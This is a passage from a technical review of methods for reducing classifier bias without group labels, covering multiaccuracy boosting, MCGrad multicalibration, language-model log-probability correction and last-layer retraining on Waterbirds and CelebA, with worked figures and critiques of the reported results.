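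These intervals also assume that new faces resemble the tested ones. The test portraits came from the same six parliaments as the audit portraits, so a correction could do well by relying on the framing or background of official photographs. Kim and colleagues did not report how a model corrected on PPB performed on photographs from other sources.

### How many layers, and how much data

Kim and colleagues report that retraining the last two layers worked best of the retraining methods they tried. On PPB, it reduced errors on darker women from 12 to 6 compared with retraining only the last layer. On LFW+a, however, it did slightly worse for Black women, with 17 errors instead of 13.

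The results of the black-box correction and last-layer retraining differed by at most one person in each group. This makes sense because the two methods are similar. Retraining the last layer fits a new linear function to the network's existing features, while the black-box method adds a few linear functions of a different set of features to the original model's log-odds. Only retraining a deeper layer lets the network learn new features from the audit data, which also requires fitting more parameters.

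Fitting more parameters usually requires more data, so the black-box method should do better relative to two-layer retraining when the audit set is small. A company that can label only a few hundred examples would therefore have a reason to use the black-box method even if the weights are available.

Results from two datasets can't separate the effect of audit-set size from the other differences between them. Retraining two layers did better than black-box correction on PPB, with 855 audit images, and worse for Black women on LFW+a, with 6,263, so more audit data doesn't seem to have favored retraining. But the total number of images is a poor measure of how much data there was about the group in question. If the audit sets had the same composition as the test sets, LFW+a contained only about 130 Black women and PPB about 180 darker women. The datasets also differ in photographic style and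 in how badly the original model did. In addition, Kim and colleagues retrained on the audit data without rebalancing the groups, which later last-layer methods often do first.

### The extra errors on men

Both methods made the classifier worse for men. On LFW+a, the error rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2% with the black-box correction and to 1.9% with two-layer retraining. The black-box correction misclassified about 135 more men and about 170 fewer women than the original model. On PPB, errors on men rose from one to four, which could be due to chance.

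Kim and colleagues write that their method doesn't significantly affect groups the model already served well, which is hard to reconcile with an error rate that more than quadrupled. The increase doesn't contradict their do-no-harm theorem, however, because the theorem's bound is loose. The bound is three times the initial error, or 2.1%, plus a tolerance term. Men were 79% of the test set, so a tolerance of α = 0.01 would add about 5 percentage points and bring the limit to roughly 7%.

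Kim and colleagues report that the black-box method lowered the overall error rate on LFW+a from 5.4% to 4.1%. The 4.1% is probably a mistake, because their error rates for women and men (11.3% and 3.2%), weighted by each group's share, give 4.9%, as do their rates for Black and non-Black people. The same calculation for last-layer retraining gives the 4.5% they report, so retraining probably made fewer errors overall than the black-box method.

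Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on the goal. The gap between women and men narrowed from 22.4 percentage points to 8.1, and only 2.5 points of that narrowing came from men doing worse. The correction clearly succeeded on worst-group accuracy, because it halved the error rate for the worst-served group, non-Black women, from 23.4% to 11.7%.

A customer might have achieved part of this improvement by simply requiring a higher score before accepting "male", since nearly all the original model's errors were women classified as men. This would also reduce errors on women while adding some on men, and it needs neither an auditor nor group labels beyond the gender labels already in the audit set. Kim and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required their algorithm.

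### Which gap was actually hidden

LFW+a is weaker evidence about hidden attributes than its error rates by race suggest. The original model misclassified 10.2% of Black people and 5.1% of everyone else, but it misclassified a smaller share of Black women (20.4%) than of other women (23.4%).

The error rate was higher for Black people in the test set because a larger share of them were women. The paper's table obscures this by listing Black men as 18.8% of the test set and non-Black women as 2.7%. Black people of both sexes made up only 4.9%, so the two figures must be swapped. With the right shares, women were 44% of the Black people and about 20% of everyone else. If the non-Black group had also been 44% women, its error rate would have been about 10.6%, slightly higher than the rate for Black people. The main gap on this dataset was therefore between women and men, and gender was the outcome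 label, which the corrector had for the whole audit set.

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) is a better test because gender can't explain a gap in error rates between darker and lighter women. The original model misclassified 39.8% of darker women and 5.2% of lighter women. The black-box correction reduced this gap from 34.6 percentage points to 11.5 without any record of skin type. Darker women still accounted for 11 of the 16 remaining errors.

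Knowledge of skin type helped shape this audit set, even though the auditor never saw that information. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the six countries so that light and dark skin would both be common, and darker women made up about a fifth of the portraits. A company that drew a random sample of its customers might find far fewer people from the group it was failing, which would give an auditor less evidence.

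### What the auditor needs to see

An auditor can correct only errors that follow some pattern in its inputs. For the face experiments, Kim and colleagues used features from a variational autoencoder, a network trained without labels to compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from that list. They found that auditing worked better with these features than with the classifier's own internal layers.

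The classifier's layers were trained to separate men from women, the task being audited, so they need not preserve details that don't help with it. Those missing details may be what distinguishes the people the classifier gets wrong. An autoencoder, by contrast, has to preserve whatever it needs to reconstruct the face. Kim and colleagues connect the result to an earlier argument in the fairness literature that detecting unfair treatment requires awareness of the characteristics involved.

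The result is encouraging for black-box correction, because a black-box corrector has no access to the classifier's internal layers. The corrector still needs an encoder that represents the affected people well. Kim and colleagues trained theirs on CelebA. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) describes that collection as skewed towards light-skinned people. An encoder with better coverage of darker faces might have given better results.

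Ye and Li simulated what happens when the inputs contain no useful information about group membership. The outcome depended on two binary variables, which stood for gender and ethnicity, and on five continuous variables, which had the same distribution in every group. When Ye and Li withheld the binary variables and did not split the data by group, none of their auditors noticeably reduced the bias. Even flexible decision trees failed, because a tree can divide people only by the variables it is given. Faces are an unusually favourable case, since a photograph contains many features correlated with race and gender.

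### What the highest-scoring portraits revealed

The auditor's output can also help a developer find the groups a model performs poorly on. Kim and colleagues examined the PPB portraits with the highest scores and found that the largest corrections went first to women and then to darker-skinned women. Men in suits received almost no correction, so the researchers inferred that the classifier might treat a suit as strong evidence that someone is a man.

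This gives a developer without group labels a starting point, but it works because a person can look at a photograph and supply the missing label. That would be much harder with a row of income data. A few extreme examples also don't show how many people in the group are affected, or how the auditor treats the rest.

Recognising a group in the pictures also does not reveal which feature causes the errors. Muthukumar and colleagues tested IBM's gender service on a close reconstruction of PPB and digitally lightened the skin in the portraits. Lightening corrected the classification of only 5 of the 212 darker women with one technique, and 9 with another. Of the 33 darker women the service misclassified, 29 had short hair, but the gap remained when Muthukumar and colleagues trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. Further analysis pointed to the lips, eyes and cheeks,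 including make-up.

The auditor may therefore have found facial features that are more common among darker women, rather than skin colour itself. The correction can still work, but it will miss darker women who lack those features and alter the scores of lighter women who have them. A developer who concluded from the portraits that skin tone was the problem might also try the wrong remedy, such as adjusting image brightness.

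### Income and disease prediction

Kim and colleagues' other two experiments used tables of personal data. In the first, they used the Adult dataset to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They removed race and gender, trained a neural network on 27,145 people, and corrected it with a decision tree auditor and audit data from 3,017 others. For comparison, they also trained a separate network on the audit data for each of the four groups.

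Error rates on Adult, in per cent:

| Group | Share of people | Original model | Black-box correction | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 62.9 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 25.3 |
| White women | 27.4 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Black men | 4.9 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| Black women | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Everyone | 100 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 19.7 |

(The 2018 drafts also swap the overall shares of Black and white people, listing 90.3% as Black in one case. The 2019 version corrects this.)

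Error rates fell in every group, but more than 80% of the errors removed were for white men, who had the highest error rate. For Black women, the model made about two fewer errors among 720 people. Their error rate was already low, probably because few of them earned more than $50,000, so a model that always predicted a low income would seldom have been wrong about them. Such a model would still miss every high earner in the group. The false negative rate would show this, but Kim and colleagues report only overall error rates.

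The auditor removed almost a quarter of the original model's errors, even though it had the same features and data on only about a ninth as many people from the same population. A well-trained network should not have left so many errors that shallow trees could correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect training of their initial models may explain some of their results.

The table does not show that blind correction beats methods that use group labels. The audit set included only about 145 Black women, too few to train a strong neural network from scratch. The separate networks also used nothing the original model had learned from 27,145 people, while the black-box correction kept it. Kim and colleagues note that there is often too little data to train a good classifier for each group. A fairer comparison would have rerun the same auditor with race and gender among its inputs.

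In the draft that retrained only the last layer, one baseline for faces is somewhat stronger because it kept the original network and retrained its last layer separately for each racial or skin-type group. This baseline misclassified 10 of the 88 darker women on PPB, compared with 11 for the blind correction, and 21 of the 147 Black women on LFW+a, compared with 12 for the blind correction. Splitting a small audit set by group evidently reduces accuracy even when most of the network stays fixed.

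The disease experiment used data on 40,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 60 recorded traits each. Kim and colleagues simulated the disease from these real traits, using a different formula for each of four groups defined by age and gender, then withheld age and gender from both the model and the auditor. With 4,000 audit examples, the overall error rate fell from 18.9% to 16.0%. It fell most for older women, who had the highest error rate, from 36.8% to 26.5%, and it didn't rise for any group.

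Separate networks for the four groups again did badly, with an error rate of 37.6% for older women. This is suspicious because the audit set contained about 600 older women, and the formula for their group was the simplest of the four, a first-degree polynomial. A simple linear classifier might well have done better than the network, so the baseline seems poorly chosen as well as short of data.

Another draft reports a much larger benefit on the UK Biobank task, with overall error falling from 36.5% to 21.6%, but its original model was far worse. Kim and colleagues had searched for good training settings for the model that started at 18.9%, and correction reduced its error by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 14.9 in the other draft. The generated outcomes may also have differed between drafts, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit can come from repairing a badly trained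 model. Later work on tabular data is consistent with this. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) cites a large study by Hansen and colleagues, who found that ordinary models were often already fairly well multicalibrated and that post-processing did not always improve calibration for the worst-served group.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Kim and colleagues released their code and the LFW+a labels, but no independent team appears to have published a replication of the face comparison. Muthukumar and colleagues did independently find uneven error rates in an uncorrected classifier. They trained a different network on CelebA, and on their reconstruction of PPB it misclassified 29.5% of darker women, 13.2% of lighter women and 2.5% of lighter men. They did not test a correction.

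The algorithm has been easier to reuse than the experiment. The documentation for *MCBoost*, an R version, demonstrates it on a 2003 US health survey of 21,588 people, with lack of health insurance as the outcome. One ridge auditor had no access to sex, race or Hispanic ethnicity. The documentation describes little change in overall accuracy and more stable accuracy across subgroups, but it gives no error rates to compare with those from 2018.

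## Later black-box correctors and their use in production

Since 2018, work on black-box correction has largely shifted from multiaccuracy to multicalibration, a stricter condition. The most widely used corrector is MCGrad, which Meta applies to hundreds of its models. Its users don't have to define any groups, but its published tests don't show whether it works when group labels are missing. In those tests, the algorithm had access to the features that defined the groups, and these usually included race and gender.

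### What multicalibration adds

Multiaccuracy requires the average residual in each group to be close to zero, and multicalibration requires this separately at each score. For every test c in the class C and every score r,

E[c(x)(f(x) − y(x)) | f(x) = r] ≈ 0.

A model can satisfy the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Suppose two groups of 200 people each receive scores of 0.2 or 0.8:

| Group | Score | People | People with the outcome |
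|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 100 | 10 |
| A | 0.8 | 100 | 90 |
| B | 0.2 | 100 | 30 |
| B | 0.8 | 100 | 70 |

In both groups the average score is 0.5 and half the people have the outcome, so the model is multiaccurate for A and B. It is also calibrated over the whole population, because 40 of the 200 people with a score of 0.2 have the outcome, as do 160 of the 200 with 0.8. But it is not multicalibrated, because the scores should be 0.1 and 0.9 in group A and 0.3 and 0.7 in group B.

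Multiaccuracy Boost audits scores above and below 1/2 separately, so it could find this error if its features revealed who was in group B. Multicalibration extends the check to every score level.

Multicalibration, the stronger condition, needs more data than multiaccuracy because only some of the people in a group have any given score. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that the smallest sample that can guarantee multicalibration to within ε is of order 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for multiaccuracy. For ε = 0.02, that is 125,000 people compared with 2,500, before constants and logarithmic factors. A company with audit data on a few thousand people can therefore expect to guarantee multicalibration only to a much looser tolerance.

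### How MCGrad works

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, describe an algorithm that starts from a model's scores and a set of people with known features and outcome labels. It then works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the people for validation, and convert everyone's score to log-odds.
2. Fit gradient-boosted decision trees to the remaining people, using both their features and their current scores as inputs. The trees' output is a correction to add to the log-odds.
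3. Multiply the corrected log-odds by a single number, chosen to minimise the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the validation set. If it has fallen, return to step 2 with the new scores. Otherwise, discard the last round and stop.
5. Fit the chosen number of rounds again, this time on all the data.

Unlike ordinary boosting, the algorithm takes the score as an input. A tree can split on the score and then on other features, which lets it isolate, say, people over 60 with scores between 0.1 and 0.3. If those people's scores are too low on average, raising them reduces the loss. The algorithm therefore finds combinations of group and score level where the model is miscalibrated, without needing a list of groups to check.

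One round is usually not enough, because the trees are fitted to errors among people with similar scores before the correction, while multicalibration concerns people with similar scores afterwards. With only one round, multicalibration error more than doubled on six of Tax and colleagues' 11 datasets. On four of the census datasets, the best number of rounds was between 20 and 35.

The multiplication in step 3 saves time. Boosting takes deliberately small steps, so each round tends to correct too little, and a multiplier slightly above 1 compensates. Trees could learn the same adjustment, but they would need many splits to approximate a simple multiplication.

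Early stopping, in step 4, guards against fitting noise. If even the first round fails to reduce the validation loss, the algorithm returns the original model unchanged. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) later proved that, under certain conditions, the error on the training data shrinks towards zero at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Their experiments confirmed that early stopping is still needed to limit error on new data. They also bounded the error on new data, but the bound shrinks only with the sixth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 64 times as many people. The bound assumes that the correction varies smoothly with the score, which isn't true of trees with sharp splits.

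Another safeguard limits how finely the trees can divide people. By default, each leaf must contain at least 160 people, and their values of f(1 − f) must sum to at least 20. When every score f in a leaf is 0.01, meeting the second condition takes about 2,000 people. Without these minimums, a tree could give very low scores to a small set of people just because nobody in the sample happened to have the outcome.

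These limits make the method a poor fit for the smallest audit sets. With the 855 faces in one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a tree could have at most five leaves, and a group of fewer than 160 people could never have its own leaf. Minorities are more likely to fall into small groups. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted people in the Adult income data into sets with identical recorded features. They found that 37% of non-white people were in sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

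### Results on 11 datasets and at Meta

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets of 11,079 to 3.2 million people, with tasks such as predicting income, employment and credit default. The model they corrected was always a logistic regression. They adapted their measure of error from *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a largely overlapping team at Meta. For each group, the measure takes the range of scores with the largest total residual and divides that total by the random variation expected in a group of that size. The multicalibration error is the largest result for any group. It measures how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, so a small bias in a very large group can count for more than a large bias in a small one.

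MCGrad reduced this error by 56.1% on average and did better than every competing method on 10 of the 11 datasets. The reduction ranged from about 3% on the smallest dataset to over 90% on one of the two largest. The model's predictions also became more accurate, with log loss falling by 10.4% on average. Some of this improvement may have come from boosted trees fitting the data better than logistic regression. Tax and colleagues don't report how ordinary boosted trees would have done with the same data.

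The production tests used stronger starting models. Tax and colleagues ran live A/B tests on Looper, a Meta platform that automates the testing of new models. The 27 models they tested were boosted trees with Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts the slope and intercept of the log-odds. Replacing Platt scaling with MCGrad gave significantly better results on 24 of the 27, and Meta adopted the new versions.

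Platt scaling normally leaves people in the same order, so it can't improve a model's ranking. MCGrad did improve the ranking, which means it used information in the features that the original models had not. For the four models with detailed figures, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking quality, rose by 1.4% to 33.4%.

On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of them, with a median improvement of 1.39%. It improved calibration for 86%, with a median reduction in error of 54%. But the safeguards didn't always work. In a later comparison of 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from different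 populations.

These results are good evidence that the method works at scale, but they reveal little about bias because none of the production figures is broken down by group. Meta also owned the models and had plenty of data about the people they scored, unlike a customer with a closed model and a small audit set.

### Which features the algorithm received

Tax and colleagues write that MCGrad doesn't require protected groups, meaning that nobody has to write definitions such as "adults in the US". The user still specifies a set of protected features, and the trees learn which combinations of them matter. This is convenient, since engineers at Meta had struggled to define relevant groups, but the method still needs group labels.

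The protected attributes included race in 9 of the 11 datasets and gender in 10. For the tests on prespecified groups, Tax and colleagues state that MCGrad had access to the features that defined those groups. A tree could therefore split directly on race or gender. The benchmark doesn't test whether MCGrad would help racial groups if race were missing from the data.

The competing methods provide some indirect evidence. Tax and colleagues measured error for the prespecified groups and for a much larger collection of groups built from all the available features. Two of the methods received membership in the prespecified groups as their group information: the original multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, and a 2025 tree-based method by Jin and colleagues.

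Average reduction in multicalibration error, in per cent:

| Method | Group information supplied | Prespecified groups | Groups built from all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | Features that define the groups | 54 | 56.1 |
| Jin and colleagues | Membership of prespecified groups | 51 | 11.9 |
| Original algorithm | Membership of prespecified groups | 36 | 1.4 |
| Isotonic regression | None | 16 | 9.6 |

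The two methods that used group membership did much better on those groups than on the larger collection, which suggests that a correction doesn't extend far beyond the groups an algorithm can identify. Here the identifiable groups were demographic and most of the others were not, whereas a company without group labels may be able to identify other groups but not demographic ones. There is no obvious reason for a correction to extend more easily in that direction. A simple, direct test would be to delete race and gender from the same datasets, run MCGrad on what remains, and use the deleted columns to measure the result.

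A company without group labels couldn't run that test on its own customers. Guy and colleagues propose generating groups automatically by repeatedly splitting people on randomly chosen features. The company could then calculate a multicalibration error without group labels, but the groups would come only from recorded features. If those features included no good proxy for race, a low error would not rule out serious miscalibration by race.

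### Why better calibration can leave the error gap unchanged

Calibrated scores can still have a large error gap, as the earlier patient example showed. In the two-group example above, a company that flags anyone with a score above 1/2 has an error rate of 10% in group A and 30% in group B. Perfect multicalibration would not move anyone's score across 1/2, so the company would make the same decisions and the gap would remain 20 percentage points.

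With a different threshold, the correction could even widen the gap. If missing a case is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.25. Before the correction, this threshold gives the same decisions as 1/2. Afterwards, the company would flag everyone in group B, including the 100 people without the outcome, and B's error rate would rise from 30% to 50%. This would still be an improvement by the company's own standard, because B's total falls from 120 to 100 when each missed case counts as three errors. Calibrated scores help the company minimize the expected number of errors weighted this way, but can also lead to very unequal error rates.

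Equalising error rates takes further post-processing. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) post-processes multicalibrated scores again to meet a chosen fairness constraint. In the experiments of *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, post-processing produced fairer classifiers when the original predictions were calibrated.

MCGrad made many models more accurate, so it may still have narrowed some error gaps, but Tax and colleagues don't report the error rates by race or gender needed to check. The extra accuracy could have mainly benefited the majority, as it did in Kim and colleagues' income experiment.

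### The dispute over isotonic regression

Isotonic regression is a much simpler correction that needs only scores and outcome labels. It fits a single rule for the whole population that replaces each score with a new one without reversing the order of any two scores. Because everyone with the same score gets the same new score, it could not help groups A and B in the example, where the scores are already right on average. It can help every group if the model makes the same kind of mistake for all of them.

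Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that this was often nearly enough. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. For simple neural networks on tabular data, multicalibration algorithms did not improve calibration in the worst group. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling, which have no settings to tune, sometimes did nearly as well as those algorithms. The comparison also took into account that data set aside for correcting a model can't be used to train it.

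Tax and colleagues reply that their results contradict this. On their benchmark, isotonic regression reduced multicalibration error by 16% for the prespecified groups, compared with 54% for MCGrad. Their appendix also reports the calibration error of the worst prespecified group, a measure that Hansen and colleagues used. The table below gives it for seven of the datasets.

Worst-group calibration error, in percentage points:

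| Dataset | People | Original model | Isotonic regression | MCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits (MEPS) | 11,079 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Mortgages (HMDA) | 114,185 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Public health insurance | 1,123,374 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Travel time | 1,458,542 | 16.9 | 20.3 | 3.5 |
| Health insurance | 3,207,990 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Employment | 3,207,990 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

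The disagreement looks much smaller here. Isotonic regression did about as well as MCGrad on the two smallest datasets, both of which Hansen and colleagues also used, but did much worse on most of the datasets with over a million people. Hansen and colleagues had also found that multicalibration algorithms worked best with large amounts of data. The starting model matters too, because a logistic regression can't represent complicated differences between groups and so leaves more for MCGrad to correct than a neural network usually would.

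Later evidence also supports trying the simple methods first. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, again found that Platt scaling performed well. In their tabular experiments with ordinary outcome labels, correction did not always reduce multicalibration error, partly because many of the models had little error to begin with. A company with a few thousand audited people should probably start with isotonic regression or Platt scaling, and use a more complex method only if it does better on held-out data.

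### Closed language models as classifiers

A company can also use a commercial language model as a classifier by describing a person in text and asking a multiple-choice question. The vendor keeps the weights and embeddings private but may return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each answer. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) uses these log probabilities to build a fairer classifier.

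One of their tasks is to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, with equalized odds across five racial categories as the goal. They remove race and sex from each person's description and ask the model three questions:

- Is the person's income above $50,000?
- If it is, what is the person's race?
- If it is not, what is the person's race?

Multiplying the answers' probabilities gives an estimate for each of the ten combinations of income and race. If the model gives a 60% chance of a high income and a 10% chance that a high earner with this description is Black, the estimated chance of both is 6%. Xian and colleagues then fit a logistic regression that adjusts these estimates to match people's true incomes and races. Finally, they use a standard fairness algorithm to fit a small classifier to the adjusted estimates. They tried three such algorithms, including the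 one from *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*.

Fitting the classifier therefore requires both a group label and an outcome label for everyone in the sample. Applying it to a new person requires only the same three queries, because the language model's prediction of race replaces the missing group label.

Xian and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open-weight models on five datasets, including criminal records, biographies and online comments. The corrected classifiers generally offered better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the uncorrected predictions, and more capable models tended to give better results. The method worked especially well with little data. On Adult, with fewer than 1,000 labelled people, it did better than fair classifiers trained on the models' embeddings or on the original table. Reducing each person to four numbers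 limited overfitting but also discarded information, so with more data the method stopped improving and the alternatives overtook it.

Xian and colleagues also tried leaving out the questions about group membership and correcting only the model's predictions of the outcome. In most cases this made the results worse. It did no harm on the criminal records, where the model predicted race with only 66% balanced accuracy, or on the biographies, where the predicted probabilities for 28 occupations were enough to identify the person's sex with 88% balanced accuracy. Fitting the fairness correction still required true group labels in these cases.

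### Group labels in other black-box methods

Many methods described as black-box need group labels throughout. *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions* (Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2022) adjusts a closed model's scores with a decision tree and recommends that the tree split first on the sensitive attribute. This split keeps a correction for one group from harming another, but a company using the method must know the group of every new person.

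In 2026, Futami and Ishida introduced a way to correct a model without ordinary outcome labels. One version uses a sample of people known to have the outcome, a sample of people whose outcomes are unknown, and an estimate of how common the outcome is. This could help a hospital that records diagnoses but can't be sure that undiagnosed patients are healthy. Their experiments still use a fixed list of groups, so whoever applies the correction must know which groups each person belongs to.

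*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) comes closer to removing the need for labels. It averages a model's predictions over different values of the protected attribute, so the attribute no longer affects the result directly. In principle, the company could query the model once for each possible value without knowing which is true. But this only helps if the model takes the attribute as an input. If it doesn't use race, for example, there is nothing to vary, and any bias that comes through addresses or other features remains.

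MCGrad and similar algorithms can run without group labels at any stage, since they accept whatever features the company has. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon proved that these algorithms can achieve multicalibration for every test in a chosen class if the trees are expressive enough and the final scores are rounded to a fixed set of values. As with Multiaccuracy Boost, the guarantee covers only groups that the available features can identify. None of these 2026 papers reports an experiment that hides race or gender from a black-box corrector of real people's scores and then measures the error gap between groups. The 2018 experiments by Kim and colleagues still appear to be the most direct evidence on that question.

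## Retraining the last layer when the weights are available

A company that has a network's weights can change the classifier itself with the least computation by retraining the last layer. This method freezes the rest of the network and refits only the final layer on data held out from the original training. In the 2018 comparison, it did about as well as the black-box correction, and it has since produced some of the best worst-group accuracies on standard benchmarks. Those results depend heavily on how well the held-out data represent each group. A company without group labels can't check this and has few ways to improve it.

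### Good features with the wrong weights

The earlier layers of a neural network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer computes a score as a weighted sum of them. Mistakes can come from either part. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that one common kind of mistake comes mostly from the final layer.

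These mistakes involve a *spurious cue*, something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no connection to it. The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the birds have a matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water. The four combinations of bird and background are the groups.

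Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a network trained on these images had learned to recognise birds by showing it birds on plain grey backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the ordinary test images, and close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. They also trained a network on data in which every background matched the bird, so it never saw a counterexample. It scored 38.4% on the ordinary test images but 94% on the grey ones. Both networks had good features for birds, but their final layers gave too much weight to the background.

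However, a strong enough cue can prevent a network from learning the harder features properly, and no change to the final layer can supply them. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, as an easy cue, and a harder object below it. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the network was wrong on every image in some groups where the two halves disagreed. A new linear classifier fitted to the network's features could still identify the lower object accurately if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less accurately if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

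### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues' method, *deep feature reweighting*, works as follows:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Take a held-out set that has both outcome labels and group labels. Keep everyone in the smallest group and draw a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
3. Run these examples through the frozen network and record their features.
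4. Discard the final layer and fit a logistic regression to the features in its place, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
5. Repeat with ten different balanced samples and average the weights.

In a balanced sample, half the waterbirds are on land, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird and the regression has to use the features of the bird itself. The samples can be small. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so each balanced sample has 532.

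The other main benchmark uses CelebA, the celebrity photographs on which Kim and colleagues trained their gender classifier. The task is to say whether someone is blond, and gender is the spurious cue because about 94% of the blond people are women. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A network trained in the usual way recognised 46.9% of the blond men in the test set as blond, or about 84 out of 180.

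Deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by the mix of groups in the training data, fell by about four percentage points on each dataset. Group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set, reached worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

Rebalancing is also more likely to have an effect when only one layer is retrained. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, in which case giving some examples more weight makes little difference. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, give this as a reason for weighting examples only when fitting the last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example and so must fit some less well in order to fit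 others better.

### Variants without group labels

Step 2 requires group labels, and three variants replace it. The simplest is *class-balanced retraining* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*), which balances the outcomes instead of the groups. On CelebA, it draws blond and non-blond people equally often and ignores gender.

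LaBonte and colleagues also introduced *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF). It compares the finished network with a copy saved early in training and picks the held-out examples on which their predictions differ most. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so these examples include a disproportionate number of people from the worst-served group. Someone then labels the outcomes for these examples, sometimes as few as 20, and the method adjusts the final layer to fit the labels.

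*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, keeps all the held-out examples but gives more weight to those the network gets wrong. It trains the network on 80% of the training data and refits the last layer on the other 20%. Example i has the weight

μᵢ = β(yᵢ) · e^(−γp̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) · e^(−γp̂ⱼ),

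where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct answer, β(y) is one divided by the number of held-out examples with outcome y, and γ controls how much the mistakes count. The sum runs over all the held-out examples, so the weights add up to 1. A separate penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

For instance, take 1,000 held-out images, of which 750 show landbirds and 250 show waterbirds, and set γ = 4. The network is confident and correct about a landbird in a forest, but it mistakes a duck on a lawn for a landbird:

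| Image | p̂ | e^(−4p̂) | β | Product | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.95 | 0.0224 | 1/750 | 0.00003 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.10 | 0.6703 | 1/250 | 0.00268 | 90 |

The duck gets 90 times the weight of the landbird. A factor of 3 comes from waterbirds being rarer, and a factor of 30 comes from the network misclassifying the duck. With γ = 0, only the first factor remains, and AFR becomes a form of class-balanced retraining.

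Worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

| Method | Uses group labels to fit the layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Retraining without any balancing | No | 88.0 | 41.9 |
| Class-balanced retraining | No | 92.6 | 73.7 |
| SELF | No | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| AFR | No | 90.4 | 82.0 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Yes | 92.9 | 88.3 |

The figures come from three papers whose networks and data splits differ slightly, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The settings for SELF and AFR were also chosen using group labels.

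In the Waterbirds column, methods without group labels do almost as well as methods with them, largely because of how the benchmark's validation set was built. In that set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so balancing the classes also balances all four groups at 25% each. Retraining on the set without balancing the classes still benefits from the even split of backgrounds. AFR's 90.4% is more informative because AFR refits the last layer on part of the training set, which is unbalanced.

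On CelebA, class balancing does little to balance the groups. Blond men make up 0.9% of the validation set, and class balancing raises their share to 3%, while full group balancing would raise it to 25%. AFR doesn't balance the groups either, because its weights depend only on the outcome and the network's prediction. A blond man and a blond woman with the same p̂ get the same weight, and there are about 16 times as many blond women. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the best weights from these two inputs, and it couldn't balance the groups either. When they used the true groups to set the weights, retraining on the same data reached 86%.

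### Why retraining works at all

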